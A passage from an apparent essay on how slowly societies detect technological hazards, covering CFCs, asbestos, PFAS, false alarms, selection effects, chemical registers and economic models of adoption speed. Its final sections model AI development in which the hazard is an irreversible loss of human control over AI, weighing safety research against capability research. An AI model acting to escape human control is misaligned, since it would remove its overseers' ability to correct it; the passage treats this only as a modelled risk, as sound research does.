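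Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who put the chance of such a disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so the figure does little to settle how safe the machine is. But a flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. That value has to come from outside the argument, and a critic who picks a large enough one can make any experiment look reckless.

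Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors in the theory, the model of the problem, and the calculation, and a reader can check for each when deciding whether to trust a forecast of harm. The theory is most reliable where people have tested its laws thoroughly for other purposes. Physicists had measured in the laboratory how CO2 absorbs infrared, so they did not have to learn it from the climate. Nobody has equally well-tested laws for how a new chemical affects a child's brain or how a large AI model behaves.

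Errors in the model are harder to exclude, because the modeller has to include every process that matters and can't prove that none is missing. Atmospheric chemists failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole because their models lacked one such process. To guard against this, Charney's panel searched for omissions that could overturn its result. Assuming the worst case also helps, because then the only omissions that matter are those that would increase the danger. But it can't help with a hazard that nobody has thought to calculate, as with CFCs before 1973.

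A second team can catch errors of calculation and sometimes errors in the model. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice the flaws are often related. The two groups whose models Charney compared had similar trouble with clouds, and Wood, who helped confirm in 1979 that the atmosphere was safe, was a protégé of Teller's. A measurement is a better check than a second calculation, provided the people making it can survive a bad result. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against measurements every day, but climate modellers had to wait decades while people went on burning coal and oil.

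## How long discovery takes, and which hazards are missed

To measure how long people take to discover a hazard, the table below gives four dates for each of six hazards, using the same rules for all of them. First wide use is the year by which ordinary people in the place named were commonly buying the product or breathing its fumes. The first warning is the year in which someone with relevant knowledge, in any country, put the danger to people on record, even if only a company's managers saw it. Detection means the same as before. The date for action is the year by which exposure had fallen to half its peak, not the year a law passed, because laws often achieve less than intended. Historians could dispute any of these dates, and several are estimates that could be wrong by a few years.

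| Hazard | First wide use | First warning | Detection | Exposure halved | Detection lag (years) | Action lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, world | 1945 | 1974 | 1974 | 1993 | 29 | 19 |
| Cigarettes, Britain | 1918 | 1939 | 1950 | 1982 | 32 | 32 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1926 | 1925 | 1979 | 1983 | 53 | 4 |
| Carbon dioxide, world | 1850 | 1965 | 1979 | not yet | 129 | 47 so far |
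| Asbestos, Britain | 1880 | 1898 | 1930 | 1980 | 50 | 50 |
| PFOS (one of the PFAS), United States | 1956 | 1978 | 2001 | 2007 | 45 | 6 |

Exposure means production for CFCs, emissions for carbon dioxide, and imports for asbestos. For cigarettes, it means the share of men who smoked, and for lead and PFOS, it means the average amount in people's blood. The carbon dioxide warning is the one President Johnson's science advisers gave him in 1965.

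The detection lags range from 29 to 129 years, and three of the six are 50 years or more. In every row except the first, a warning came 11 to 54 years before detection. More research could most easily have shortened the time between warning and detection, since someone had already pointed out where to look.

### Asbestos and PFAS

Asbestos is a mineral that splits into fine fibres, which do not burn and can be spun into cloth or mixed into cement. British industry used it widely from about 1880, at first to insulate boilers and pipes. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers and looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Two government investigators, Merewether and Price, published the first proper survey of asbestos workers in 1930. They found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 workers they examined. The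 government then required dust controls in asbestos factories, but not on building sites or in shipyards, and asbestos imports kept growing for decades.

Besides scarring the lungs, asbestos causes cancer. In 1955 Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers were about ten times as likely as other men to die of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, an otherwise very rare cancer of the lining of the chest, even in people who had only lived near a mine. Mesothelioma usually appears more than thirty years after exposure. If the hazard counted were mesothelioma instead of scarred lungs, the detection lag for asbestos would be 80 years and the action lag 20.

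PFAS, short for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are thousands of synthetic compounds with carbon-fluorine bonds. Many repel both water and grease, and almost nothing in nature fully breaks them down. 3M used chemicals related to one of them, PFOS, in Scotchgard, a fabric protector it began selling in 1956. In 1978 the company tested PFOS on monkeys, and those given the higher doses died within weeks. In the late 1990s its chemists found PFOS in samples from blood banks across the United States. 3M told the Environmental Protection Agency, and in May 2000 it announced it would stop making PFOS. A year later John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan reported traces of PFOS in animals from the Arctic to the middle of the Pacific.

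The action lag for PFOS is short because the manufacturer gave it up before most outside specialists knew there was a problem. The longest delay was inside the company, which made the announcement 22 years after the monkeys died. The table would show a much longer action lag for PFAS as a group, since many of them are still in use. It took until 2012 for a scientific panel to find probable links between six diseases and PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon.

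The results depend heavily on the dates chosen. People have released most of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1950, and if wide use began then, the detection lag is 29 years instead of 129. The action lag for leaded petrol is only four years because catalytic converters had already forced American refiners to sell unleaded petrol. It would be 42 years if counted to the end of sales in Algeria. If British specialists accepted the danger of smoking only in 1962, when the Royal College of Physicians reported on it, the detection lag is 44 years and the action lag is 20.

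But choosing a different detection date only shifts years between the lag before detection and the lag after it. The total time from wide use to halved exposure was 48 years for CFCs, 51 for PFOS, 57 for leaded petrol, 64 for cigarettes and 100 for asbestos.

### What became of the warnings

A long gap between warning and detection could mean that scientists needed the time, or that nobody followed up on the warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined fourteen hazards, including X-rays, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. The agency asked experts on each hazard when the first credible warning appeared, what officials and others did about it, what this cost, and what others could learn.

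The European Environment Agency's concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that the gap between identifying a problem and acting on it was usually years or decades, and in some cases over a century. People often knew enough long before regulators took decisive action, but the information did not reach the regulators or they discounted it. The chapter distinguishes ignorance across a whole society from ignorance among decision-makers. Nobody suspected CFCs of causing harm before the 1970s, but in most of the other cases somebody knew something useful that the decision-makers did not. Better science is the obvious remedy for society-wide ignorance, but it does much less for ignorance among decision-makers.

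Mad cow disease is the clearest example of failing to investigate a hazard. Scientists identified it in British cattle in 1986. The government reassured the public that there was no evidence that cows passed it to their calves, but did not begin research on this until 1989. That research eventually showed that cows did pass it on. The government also favoured the theory that cattle had caught the disease from sheep, but experiments to test this began only in 1996. Asbestos is another example. Between 1898 and the 1920s, people recommended studies of deaths among asbestos workers. The methods existed, but nobody monitored the workers' health systematically.

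The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), adds cases including lead in petrol, mercury and DDT. It attributes delay to the novelty of the problems, inconsistent evaluation of the evidence, opposition from companies and established scientists, and institutions that prefer the status quo. One of its chapters, *More or less precaution?*, also criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that an exposure causes harm. Such caution is reasonable in a journal, where a false claim misleads other researchers, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to let people's exposure continue.

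The agency's director writes in the preface to the first volume that lack of political will mattered even more than lack of trusted information. If he is right, the weakest step in the optimistic argument is the third, from knowing about a harm to preventing it. That is plausible for asbestos and sulphur dioxide. It is less convincing for lead, because there was a warning in 1925 but no evidence yet of what low doses do to children.

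Some people did heed early warnings. The 2001 volume opens with London in 1854, when the physician John Snow traced cholera deaths to a water pump in Broad Street and persuaded the parish to remove its handle, about thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium. The United States banned most CFC spray cans before anyone had observed the harm. In 1986, Sweden stopped farmers from feeding antibiotics to animals to speed their growth, long before the rest of Europe did. But the agency found such clear examples relatively scarce, and removing a pump handle and changing the gas in spray cans were also unusually cheap.

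The way the agency chose its cases limits how far one can generalise from them. For the second volume, its editors took advice from an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of scientists who study occupational and environmental health. They looked for authors who already knew each case well. Most of the cases are hazards on which people failed to act in time, and the agency presents the project as an illustration of the consequences of neglecting precaution. The cases are therefore good evidence of how delay happens, but not of how often. The six hazards in the table have the same limitation because all of them are notorious, and books seldom cover faults that show up within minutes of use.

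### False alarms

Critics of precaution object that many warnings are wrong and that acting on them is expensive. In preparing the first volume, the agency asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution and received none it thought suitable. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the second volume, searched for such cases. It builds on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), which proposed defining a regulatory false alarm as a case where regulators took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

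Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from four works, including a 1995 book by Aaron Wildavsky. They then checked each one against reviews by scientific bodies. They classified 28 as real risks, among them ozone depletion and global warming, which critics had put on their lists. The evidence on another 32 was unsettled. In 11 cases nobody had regulated anything, in 7 the critics had ignored part of the risk, and in 6 the real issue was that reducing one risk would increase another. Only four were false alarms:

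- In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some were harmed by it, and the epidemic never came.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but, as most scientists now agree, not in humans.
- In 1968 it withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animal studies that later reviews did not bear out.
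- In 1971 it encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because a blight had destroyed much of the previous crop. The blight returned but did far less damage.

Two of the four are not hazards of a technology, since flu and blight are natural. The count is not a false-alarm rate of 4 in 88, though it looks very reassuring for a technology's critics.

The 88 cases are complaints that critics happened to publish, and the proper comparison would be with all the precautionary measures that governments have taken. If regulators keep a harmless product off the market, nobody uses it and few people have a reason to go on testing it, so the mistake may go unnoticed. The definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, frightened British parents vaccinated fewer children,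 but Hansen and Tickner do not count the case because no government withdrew the vaccine. The definition also excludes rules that cost a fortune to prevent a tiny but real risk, which are a large part of what critics object to.

The share of false alarms depends mostly on the 32 unsettled cases. If all of them turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Some surely will. Mobile phones were in this group, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer. Others may prove harmful. Critics had also listed as a false alarm the claim that Teflon causes health problems, eight years before the panel reported on PFOA. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their finding that most alleged false alarms are not known to be false is solid, since 28 real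 risks is a lot for such a list, but it is not enough to support their broader conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

### Why the Comet took two years

Some hazards are discovered far faster than any in the table. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, treats safety as something a society's institutions can supply well or badly. His "safety loop" is the feedback by which harm from a product leads people to make it safer. The loop works only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the product, and can make the manufacturer suffer for it.

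The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. One broke up in the air near Elba in January 1954 and another near Naples that April, killing 56 people in total. The fleet stopped flying within days, before anyone knew the cause. British engineers then put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure, as happens in flight, until the metal cracked at the corner of a window. By the autumn they knew that repeated pressurisation was tearing the cabins open, a detection lag of about two and a half years. The test simulated years of flying in a few weeks, so the engineers did not have to wait for more aircraft to fail.

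Every part of the loop worked. The deaths were sudden and public, the wreckage showed which machine had caused them, and the buyers were a few airlines that had expert staff and could switch to a competitor. Boeing soon took much of the market.

Now suppose a product kills the same number, 56 people a year, by slightly raising the risk of heart disease in a country where 150,000 people die of it annually. Chance alone moves a total of that size up or down by roughly its square root, about 390 deaths a year. The product would have to kill nearly 800 people a year before the total stood out clearly, and then only if statisticians knew exactly how many deaths to expect without it. In practice, changes in diet, medicine and the age of the population also affect the total. In the mid-1980s, Kates noted in *Managing Technological Hazards* that American statisticians measured car accidents well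 but the chronic effects of toxic chemicals badly, because the effects were latent or scientists did not understand the causes.

The loop failed at different points for the hazards in the table. Smokers bought the cigarettes that harmed them, but they fell ill decades after they started. Drivers bought leaded petrol, but children breathed the exhaust. Nobody could have noticed an injury from their own can of hairspray. Nielsen argues that a market may fail to supply some kinds of safety or even work against them, and leaded petrol is a fair example of both. A competitor selling unleaded petrol in 1930 would have had no satisfied customers to point to, because the fuel was worse and the health benefit would have gone to other people's children.

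### The hazards nobody counts

Some hazards are much easier to detect than others, so the known hazards are a biased sample of all hazards. This is a *selection effect*. Historians can study only hazards that somebody detected, so every case they study ends in detection, no matter how many hazards people miss.

This can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 hazardous products come into use in the same year, and a historian looks back on them sixty years later.

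| Type of hazard | In use | Detected within 60 years | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injures the user within days | 40 | 38 | 2 years |
| Causes a rare disease after decades | 30 | 15 | 35 years |
| Adds slightly to a common disease | 30 | 3 | 55 years |
| All | 100 | 56 | 14 years |

The historian knows only of the 56 hazards that the society has detected, with an average lag of 14 years. The society has missed another 44, so it learns less quickly than it appears to. Of those 44, 27 are in the last group, which makes up almost a third of the hazards in use but only a twentieth of those in the history. The average lag is also too low, because a hazard that takes seventy years to detect isn't in the figures yet.

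Worse, the historian cannot notice the error. If the last group had contained 300 hazards instead of 30, and people had still detected three, society would have found only 15 per cent of its hazards instead of 56 per cent, yet the recorded history would be the same. Ozone, tobacco and lead show that modern science can find well-hidden hazards, but more examples like these would not show what share it finds.

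The number of undetected hazards can be roughly estimated with a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, suppose two teams independently search the same set of products for hazards. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 30 are 60 per cent of the total, which is therefore about 50. The teams found 46 between them, so about four remain undetected.

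This works only if every hazard is about equally easy to find. Two teams reading accident reports would agree closely and both miss the slow poisons, so their estimate would be far too low. A better check is to examine randomly chosen products thoroughly for every kind of harm, including harm nobody has complained about. But this is much more expensive, and it cannot make a disease that takes thirty years to develop appear any sooner.

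### Catastrophes without survivors

The selection effect is extreme when a hazard can kill the people who would have recorded it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) discusses this mainly for natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. Scientists often estimate how frequent these are from traces of past ones. But nobody could find traces of a recent disaster that wiped out humanity, so these estimates tend to be too low.

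Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the chance that a disaster happens in some past period, and Q is the chance that humans survive it. Among people who exist afterwards, the chance that the disaster lies in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, the disaster strikes 100 of every 200 planets and leaves people alive on 10 of them. The other 100 escape it, so 110 planets are inhabited, and only 10 of those, about 9 per cent, have a disaster in their history. People on the 110 planets might take 9 per cent as the risk, when the true figure is 50 per cent, 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record gives no reassurance about disasters that nobody could survive.

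The argument applies only where people estimate the risk largely from the Earth's own past. Astronomers can use telescopes to count the asteroids on dangerous orbits, and that count doesn't depend on whether humanity was lucky. People can similarly assess a technology by understanding its mechanism, as the physicists did when they calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the air.

The model treats P as fixed, but someone who doesn't know P could take survival as evidence that it is low. With Q at one tenth, people survive a period 55 per cent of the time if P is one half, and 99 per cent of the time if P is one in a hundred. Over ten such periods, survival is about 360 times as likely if P is one in a hundred. Philosophers dispute whether one may reason this way, since nobody could have found themselves on a planet without survivors. But if this reasoning is sound, a long unbroken record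 is reassuring, and the shadow is much fainter than the model suggests.

None of the six hazards in the table came close to killing everyone who might have studied it, so the ordinary selection effect matters much more for them than the shadow does. The shadow matters for a wider claim that optimists sometimes make, that humanity will survive the next technology because it has survived all the others so far. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, which is too short a time to rule out a one per cent chance of catastrophe each year, even ignoring the shadow. A world with that risk would have about a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without a catastrophe.

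### The unexamined chemicals

Chemicals offer the best real evidence about undetected hazards, because governments keep registers of them. In *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (2020), Wang, Walker and colleagues combined 22 registers from 19 countries and regions and found over 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, up to three times as many as earlier estimates. Companies had kept the identities of more than 50,000 confidential, and the registers described up to 70,000 others only ambiguously, so an outside scientist who wanted to check them all would be unable to identify about a third.

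The registers also understate the task. According to the University of York, many of the substances that chemicals turn into after release have been little studied, and they may behave quite differently from the original chemicals. On the other hand, far more chemicals exist than anyone needs to worry about. *Chemistry must respond to the crisis of transgression of planetary boundaries* puts the number of known chemicals at around 200 million, growing by about 10 million a year, but chemists have made less than a gram of many of them.

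Nobody has a good worldwide count of how many registered chemicals have had a proper safety assessment, partly because assessments range from a quick comparison with similar molecules to decades of study. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities"*, says only that it is "a fraction". Cancer assessments give some idea of the scale. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has classified about a thousand substances and other exposures since the early 1970s, or roughly one for every 350 entries on the registers. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the agency had judged only one of them probably not to cause cancer in humans. Many of the rest may well be harmless, but the evidence is not strong enough to show it.

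Kunnas was answering *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues, 2022), which argues that the production and release of new substances are growing faster than the world's capacity to assess and monitor them. A planetary boundary is a limit on human pressure beyond which the Earth may no longer be a safe place to live, and the paper concludes that humanity has crossed the one for synthetic substances, including plastics. Kunnas objects that the paper does not show where this boundary lies. In his view, it measures a limit of society, namely whether chemical screening keeps up with new chemicals.

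Kunnas's version is more useful for assessing the claim that detection keeps pace with new hazards, and on that reading the evidence is unfavourable. It isn't conclusive, because an unassessed chemical is not necessarily a hazard. Regulators could fall behind on the number of chemicals screened and still catch most of the dangerous ones if they chose well which to examine first. PFAS are a discouraging example. Their makers knew from the start that the compounds were extremely durable, and the European Environment Agency argues that durability alone should have been a warning with CFCs and other long-lasting chemicals. Yet regulators let PFAS spread for half a century. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary*, a 2022 paper on PFAS, still reports critical gaps in the data on a large proportion of synthetic substances.

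In 2026 *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* criticised a later proposal to set the boundary at zero, which would mean releasing no synthetic substances. It objected partly because societies depend on these substances, and partly because nobody has the capacity to assess their growing number thoroughly. Under a limit of zero, regulators would not need to tell dangerous substances from safe ones, because neither could be released.

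## When learning keeps ahead of danger

Regulators fall behind on chemicals because companies register new ones faster than anyone can assess them. How far a society falls behind on hazards in general depends on how many it creates each year and how long it takes to detect each one. If both numbers hold steady, a simple formula gives the *undetected stock*, which is the number of hazards in use that nobody has yet recognised:

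undetected stock = hazards created per year × average detection lag

Suppose a society creates ten hazards a year and detects each one after thirty years. At any moment, it has not yet detected those from the past thirty years, so the stock of undetected hazards is 10 × 30 = 300. Twenty of the thirty years are latency. Scientists spend the other ten on analysis, which means noticing the harm, tracing its cause and convincing other specialists.

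Now suppose that science becomes ten times as fast. Analysis takes one year instead of ten, but the harm still takes twenty years to appear, so the lag falls only from 30 years to 21. If faster science also produces new technologies ten times as fast, the society creates 100 hazards a year, and the stock of unknown hazards rises to 100 × 21 = 2,100, seven times as many as before.

For any speed-up s, the stock is

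10s × (20 + 10/s) = 200s + 100

The part that comes from analysis stays at 100 hazards however fast the scientists work, because the speed-up cancels out. The part that comes from latency grows in proportion to s.

People living through the change would probably mistake it for a triumph. In the first year, scientists would clear the backlog of hazards whose harm had already appeared, making 100 discoveries instead of the usual ten. For the next twenty years, the society would add 100 new hazards a year, but scientists would find only ten a year because only the old hazards would be reaching the end of their latency.

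All this assumes that society creates hazards faster in proportion to the speed of science, which may be too pessimistic. With a lag of 21 years, the stock stays at 300 if society creates about 14 hazards a year. Making science ten times as fast therefore reduces the stock if hazards are created less than about 43 per cent faster as a result.

### Escaping the wait

Predicting hazards by calculation avoids the problem because nobody has to wait for the harm. Suppose theorists can predict a share q of the hazards within a year of their release, and the rest still take 21 years to detect. The average lag is then 21 − 20q years. To hold the stock at 300 while creating 100 hazards a year, the society needs an average lag of three years, so theorists would have to predict nine hazards in ten (q = 0.9). They predicted two of the six in the historical table, CFCs and carbon dioxide.

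A laboratory can also make a harm appear sooner by speeding up the process that causes it, as engineers did when they tested the Comet in a water tank. But they had to suspect pressurisation before they could test for it, and nobody knows how to reproduce the effects of thirty years of smoking in a few weeks.

A count of hazards also doesn't measure how severe they are. If one hazard in a thousand can cause a catastrophe, the chance that the stock contains at least one hidden hazard of this kind is 26 per cent with 300 hazards and 88 per cent with 2,100. But if scientists examine the most dangerous technologies first, the larger stock might consist mainly of minor hazards, such as brittle glue, and be the safer of the two.

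### Learning by waiting and learning by use

A society can also choose how quickly to adopt a technology, and several economists have studied the best pace when people are still learning whether it is dangerous. The best pace depends on how they learn. *Learning by waiting* means gaining knowledge as time passes while the scale of use stays fixed. *Learning by use* means gaining knowledge by building or deploying more of the technology.

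In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, and that wider adoption doesn't speed up this learning. Wider adoption does increase the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

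In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans assumes that regulators discover a technology's harms only when people adopt it, so they learn nothing by delaying. This assumption generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can withdraw the technology afterwards.

An invented example, much simpler than either model, shows why the assumptions matter so much. In it, a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. At full scale, it brings a benefit of 10 a year if good and does damage of 8 a year if bad. The plan covers ten years. After the first year, people go to full scale unless they know the technology is bad, in which case they stop expanding and, if they can, withdraw it. In the first two columns, a year of waiting reveals whether the technology is good or bad. In the last two, only a year of use reveals this,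 though use at a tenth of full scale is enough. The figures are average net benefits over the ten years.

| First year | Learn by waiting, irreversible | Learn by waiting, reversible | Learn by use, irreversible | Learn by use, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 10 | 46 | 10 | 46 |
| No use | 45 | 45 | 9 | 41 |
| A tenth of full scale | 41.5 | 45.1 | 41.5 | 45.1 |

Full-scale adoption in the first year yields a gain of 100 over the decade if the technology is good. If it is bad and irreversible, the loss is 80, and the average of the two outcomes is 10. If people can withdraw it after a year, the loss is only 8 and the average is 46. Irreversibility matters far more to a hasty adopter than to a cautious one. It can be physical, as with CFCs already in the air, or economic, as in Collingridge's example of cars.

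A small trial is either the best choice or within 3.5 points of it in every column, so it suits a society that doesn't know which column it is in. Wildavsky roughly advises such trials, and the advice works here only because a year of small-scale use reveals the truth.

### An adaptive speed limit

People usually learn in both ways at once. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in one model. At each date, a firm can raise the scale of its technology or hold it steady, but never reduce it. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the benefit or harm. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more eager to expand than society would be, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm.

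Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale at each date and sets the next cap based on what it has learned by then. It might allow driverless taxis in two cities this year, then allow them in ten next year, or keep the limit at two if the accident figures are bad. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and does as it likes. To set the caps, the regulator works out how fast it would expand if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has.

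They prove that no tax or other limit gives society a better guarantee than the caps do, if the guarantee must hold whatever the firm privately knows and however keen it is to expand. The firm may know no more than the regulator, and then no rule can do better than the path the regulator would have chosen itself. The caps guarantee at least that much. A firm that expands right up to them follows the regulator's path, and one that stays below them has a reason to hold back, such as bad news or the prospect of learning more next year. Because the firm is keener to expand than society is, any reason strong enough to restrain the firm is strong enough for society too.

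Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to abandon it later. But the argument applies only when the firm is too bold. A speed limit does nothing about a firm that is too timid, such as one that sees little profit in a vaccine that mostly benefits people who never buy it.

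It matters whether learning comes before expansion because the firm cannot reduce the scale afterward. A society that expands first may learn too late to act on facts it could have used if it had waited.

Learning by waiting and learning by use can also affect each other. Mathematicians who study such problems often assume that the two give independent information. Koh and Sanguanmoo drop this assumption because evidence from large-scale use can change the meaning of earlier evidence. Suppose a few patients in a small trial of a sleeping pill develop an irregular heartbeat, and their doctors put it down to chance. When a million people take the pill and thousands develop the same symptom, the first few cases look more like a side effect. Some side effects also appear only after many people have used a product for a long time. We can therefore learn less from twenty years of a small trial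 plus one year of mass use than from twenty years of mass use.

The model is still too simple for slow poisons because it assumes that what people can know at a given date depends on the date and the scale they have reached, but not on when they reached it. In the model, a country that took up cigarettes last year would know as much about them as one that took them up thirty years ago, if both had reached the same scale. Regulators who set caps this way could raise them much too fast unless they also counted the years since exposure began.

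### The optimists' best case

Going slowly is also dangerous if people already live with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the strongest argument for speed on these grounds in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is.

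Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year during a dangerous period that lasts 100 years, and that more advanced technology then removes the danger. The total risk, usually called the cumulative hazard, is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The chance of surviving is

e^(−0.1) ≈ 90.5 per cent

If technology advances twice as fast, people get through the same dangerous stages in fifty years. The cumulative hazard falls to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to 95.1 per cent. If technology stops halfway, people face a risk of 0.1 per cent every year for ever, and a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually. Faster growth may bring the worst years forward, so people alive now could face more risk even though the total risk falls.

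The model includes no reason to expect the danger to end, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add one. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up a growing share of their income for safety. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, as some economists believe pollution does when countries develop. In their worked example, the annual risk is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap of ten years in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of risk at a little over 0.1 per cent a year.

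The argument needs several assumptions. The first is that the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep catastrophe from being certain. If catastrophe is certain, hurrying cannot make it any likelier. In the version with rising wealth, the rate falls fast enough only if the satisfaction people get from extra consumption declines steeply, and if they can buy more safety as technology advances without consuming less than before.

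Everything that affects the risk must also speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate rises with the level of technology but falls as protective policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable. In year t, the hazard rate is

(1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

where k sets how fast technology grows. If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future years is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If k rises to 1.5 while protection keeps to its old timetable, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and nobody survives in the long run. Latency ties part of what people learn about hazards to just such a timetable. A society that doubles its rate of invention doesn't halve the time a cancer takes to develop.

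The planner in the version with rising wealth also knows how dangerous each technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model deals with known risks. It is therefore about how much a society will spend on safety, and it does not show that faster growth would help anyone discover which hazards to guard against. An optimist who wants to show that technology reveals its own hazards would have to establish that link separately.

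Finally, the simple argument for speed works only if the danger comes from having a technology rather than from developing it. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, hurrying means running the same experiments sooner, and the total risk stays the same. If experiments are more dangerous when people run many at once, hurrying increases the total risk. For example, if doubling the speed of development quadruples the annual risk, people face that risk for half as long, but the total risk still doubles.

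In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, goes further: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's statement that faster growth increases the danger from development if that danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. In that case, they expect the safest growth rate to be above zero, but it can be finite, so a society could exceed it.

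### Safety research and capability research

Whether a delay lowers risk depends on what people learn during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for AI. A laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Capability, written F, ranges from 0, for an AI that can do all software engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

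The hazard rate is now a monthly one:

hazard per month = (danger of having the current AI + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S is the laboratory's stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard, so adding it three times reduces the hazard to an eighth.

Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, which leaves the total danger of advancing unchanged but adds months of danger from the AI that already exists. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down increases the risk. In that case, a rule that slows capability research enough to delay the end of development by a year would make a catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely in Gan's numerical scenario. This supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed, but only if nobody learns anything useful from the extra time.

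When safety research does work, Gan derives a condition for a short pause. A pause reduces the total risk if

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of the current AI

At the start of the scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is about 0.002, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about sixteen months of development, because by then the current AI is very dangerous and little of the hazard is still ahead. The condition assumes that the laboratory later resumes development at the pace it would otherwise have followed, and that its knowledge does not lose value.

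In the scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The regulator wants to keep the hazard below 0.049 a month, which is nearly a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each month. It can allow at most 12 months of delay, because a rival could catch up in about a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would cause a catastrophe after about eleven days on average. That is 57 times the regulator's limit, so the laboratory would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take at least 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.

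Seventeen months fits within the thirty available, but this calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan proposes that the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research for a year and then follow its original development plan. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the plan then takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can be used for safety research. This meets both the ceiling and the deadline as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if the laboratory goes at full speed and safety research is as productive as assumed. Customers would get no service for the thirty months.

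### When safety knowledge goes out of date

The figure of 8 per cent assumes that everything the laboratory learns from its early systems still protects people from the later ones. Gan also considers what happens if some of that knowledge goes out of date. When capability rises by ΔF, the fraction that survives is

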